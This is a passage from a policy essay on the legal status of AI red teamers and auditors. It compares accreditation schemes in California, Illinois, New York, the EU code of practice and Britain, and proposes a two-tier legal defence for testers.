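Independence is the main reason to use outsiders, but it is difficult to maintain when the company controls the model. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article carried by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. It could hardly have studied the agents without OpenAI's help, which shows that even an outside investigator with an excellent reputation may be unable to do the work unless the company being investigated agrees to support it. This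 does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

Longpre and colleagues point out that rigorous testers often need to see more than a chatbot's answers. They may need the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, a version without safety training, and a copy that does not change during the study. Accreditation alone provides none of these, so a useful scheme would also have to include a right of access.

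The law can also regulate how testers are paid. California will let approved verifiers charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but payment may not depend on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive to write a favourable report, though a verifier may still hope to be hired again. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, the think tank that published Klyman and colleagues' memo, also published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them and assign them to audits. Developers would not choose their auditors, so they could not reward lenient ones with more work. The clearinghouse would need reliable funding, and companies would have to accept auditors they had not chosen.

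### The new laws on AI auditors

An AI auditor mainly checks whether a company has done what the law or its own policy requires. That may involve attacking a model, but an auditor could spend the whole engagement reading documents. The new American laws deal with auditors in this sense.

California's SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations". Universities, non-profits and companies can all apply. Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks, and the agency must consider their staff, conflicts of interest and independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending members that consider matters such as false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Developers don't have to use these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's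 author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

SB 813's one liability provision covers lawsuits over harm from an AI system. In such a lawsuit, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This could help a developer show that it took care, but it does not help an auditor facing hacking charges or a lawsuit from the developer.

AB 1405, which the governor signed the same day according to CIO Dive, sets up a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. Under the terms set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during an audit, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must disclose the audit's limitations, including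 any important gaps in their access. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, but only after written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

Registration mostly involves supplying information and paying a fee, so it is weaker evidence of skill than designation under SB 813. Whether red teamers must register depends on whether their work is a covered audit, meaning one that assesses controls or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot on their own initiative is not assessing it on behalf of anyone else and should not need to register. A firm paid to attack a developer's safeguards might have to register if the developer needs those safeguards to comply with a California law, and it would pay the fee without getting any protection in return.

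From 2028, the Illinois Act requires large developers to hire an independent and competent third-party auditor of their choice every year, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but can restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read the material on its premises. Failing to arrange the audit can cost a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Under Section 30, the Act does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws, which makes it very hard to argue that a statutory audit excuses an offence.

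New York's proposal would go further than either state in deciding who may do the work. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), large developers could use only state-accredited verifiers for their annual reports from 2029. Regulations would set the grounds for revoking accreditation and could bar a verifier's employees from working for AI developers for a period after they leave. The bill creates no defence for verifiers. It was still in committee in late August 2026, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, and the legislative session closes at the end of the year.

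### Access by agreement

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its commitments are more useful to outside evaluators than a licence. Signatories with the most capable models agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. They also agree to give an adequate number of evaluators free access after release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing and publishing. Evaluators must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the model or misusing other people's data.

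The promise covers suspensions as well as lawsuits, so it combines both safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But it binds only the company, so an evaluator who produced an illegal image would still need a defence under national law.

Developers have also begun to check identities before they let people use a model's most dangerous skills. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers can use its full cyber abilities. A programme called Daybreak is meant to widen that access, which security firms need to find flaws before criminals do. But the approval covers only the use of the model. A verified tester who uses the model on a hospital's network without the hospital's consent breaks the same law as an unverified one, and may find it harder to claim they didn't know better.

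In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could combine an employee's access with an outsider's independence, provided the company cannot remove them because it dislikes their findings. They could examine how the company tests for CSAM, but the company could not authorise them to make such images.

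| Scheme | What the status gives | Protection from prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| CHECK and CREST | Eligibility for certain work, or evidence of skill | None; the customer's consent makes access lawful |
| Singapore's licence | Permission to sell penetration testing | Only from a charge of trading without a licence |
| DORA | Eligibility to test financial firms | None beyond the firm's consent |
| Digital Services Act | A right to platform data for a project | None |
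| EU code of practice | Access, and a promise of no retaliation | None; the company's consent may answer a hacking charge |
| California, Illinois and New York | Recognition as an auditor, or a role in a required audit | None |
| Verified access and embedded evaluators | Use of restricted models, or a place inside the company | None beyond the company's consent |
| Britain's section 111 | Testing for listed illegal material | A defence, once regulations and an authorisation exist |

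### Who would be left out

Accreditation tends to favour people with an institution behind them over those who find bugs on their own. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, a disclose.io post, calls this a "verification tilt". New York's existing law on AI developers exempts accredited universities that do academic research from its duties, but has no equivalent exemption for independent researchers. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests giving "verified organizations and developers" early access to a model's ability to find software flaws. The post also notes that none of the state measures decides who gets access to a model, so for now the tilt is mostly in the wording.

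The companies' own programmes provide more direct evidence. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of admission, while applicants without connections might never hear back. That impression came from informal discussions in 2024, and OpenAI may have changed its practice since. Klyman and colleagues write that much published research comes from groups with direct links to the companies they assess. Thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the legal risk.

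Excluding testers who lack accreditation would make unfamiliar flaws harder to find, because assessors write entry criteria around the flaws that experts already know about. An artist noticed that Midjourney was reproducing copyrighted pictures, and no penetration testing exam would have covered the skill needed to spot this. Speakers of languages that developers neglect are also well placed to find failures that an accredited team in London or San Francisco would miss.

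Accrediting some testers without giving the rest a legal defence could leave independent testers worse off than before. Once accredited testers exist, a prosecutor can ask why the accused never applied to become one, and a company can tell an uninvited researcher that accredited testers are already looking into the problem. Neither is a good legal argument where the law does not require accreditation, but both could influence whether a prosecutor brings charges or a nervous researcher stops testing.

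Excluding some testers from work with abuse images is still justified, because that work requires secure storage and supervision. The argument for open entry is much weaker for such work than for testing a chatbot for racial bias.

Better admission rules would help slightly. Disclose.io asks developers to define "vetted" in writing, so that people without an institution can qualify. Longpre and colleagues propose letting universities, charities and public research bodies approve testers instead of the companies. Each body would have its own account keys and would answer for any misuse that the company traced to those keys. They acknowledge that companies could still pick only a few partners or leave out the most critical ones. Universities might also approve only their own staff if they had to answer for every misuse.

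### A two-tier answer

The law could avoid much of this problem by requiring accreditation only where it is needed. Anyone doing ordinary testing would have a conduct-based defence if they acted in good faith, did no more than necessary to show the flaw, reported it promptly and protected other people's data. The Belgian and Portuguese laws already work roughly like this for hacking. An AI version should expressly cover harmful and discriminatory outputs as well as security flaws, and let researchers repeat a prompt often enough to measure a failure rate. Testers would not need a certificate to use this defence, but a judge could treat training or membership of a professional body as evidence of care.

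Making or possessing the output of some tests is itself a crime, most clearly with CSAM. For these tests, a public authority would approve the organisation, its staff and the work in advance. The scheme would resemble Britain's section 111, but add published criteria, a deadline for decisions, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal.

The Digital Services Act makes a similar division for platform data. Vetted researchers can request non-public data, while others, including those at non-profit bodies, can use publicly accessible data under lighter conditions without being vetted. By contrast, the British government's reported plan for hacking law would require accreditation even for scanning, one of the least dangerous things a security researcher does.

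A tester without an authorisation might ask an image generator for something innocent and get an illegal picture. The law should protect that person if they stop, report it and follow instructions about deletion, even if there are three or more images. Independent researchers who suspect that a model can produce CSAM should also be able to contribute without handling the material, by sending their suspicions to a named tester who would have to investigate or explain why not.

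Whether an output is criminal is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. In the United States, a chatbot's working recipe for a pathogen may be legal to receive, while a crude obscene drawing of an imaginary child may not be. Under this proposal, the recipe would fall into the open tier. That is acceptable for criminal liability, because researchers don't need immunity from an offence they haven't committed. Developers can still restrict who tests their biological safeguards, as OpenAI does with its bounty. Britain's terrorism law needs separate treatment. Parliament could add AI safety testing to the law's listed examples of a reasonable excuse, which would protect careful testers without a new licensing system.

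Impostors could still try to exploit the open tier, as they could Belgium's law, and courts would sometimes rule wrongly. But these mistakes would involve hacking and ordinary harmful text, while testers who generate abuse images would already have been vetted.

The two tiers would also leave some of the hardest cases unresolved. A foreign court need not recognise either defence, and neither would cover an agent that enters a third party's network if nobody had meant to test that network. A criminal defence also would not stop a developer from closing a tester's account. The open tier would therefore work best alongside a duty on large developers not to retaliate against testers who met its conditions. Several companies told Klyman and colleagues in 2024 that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to.
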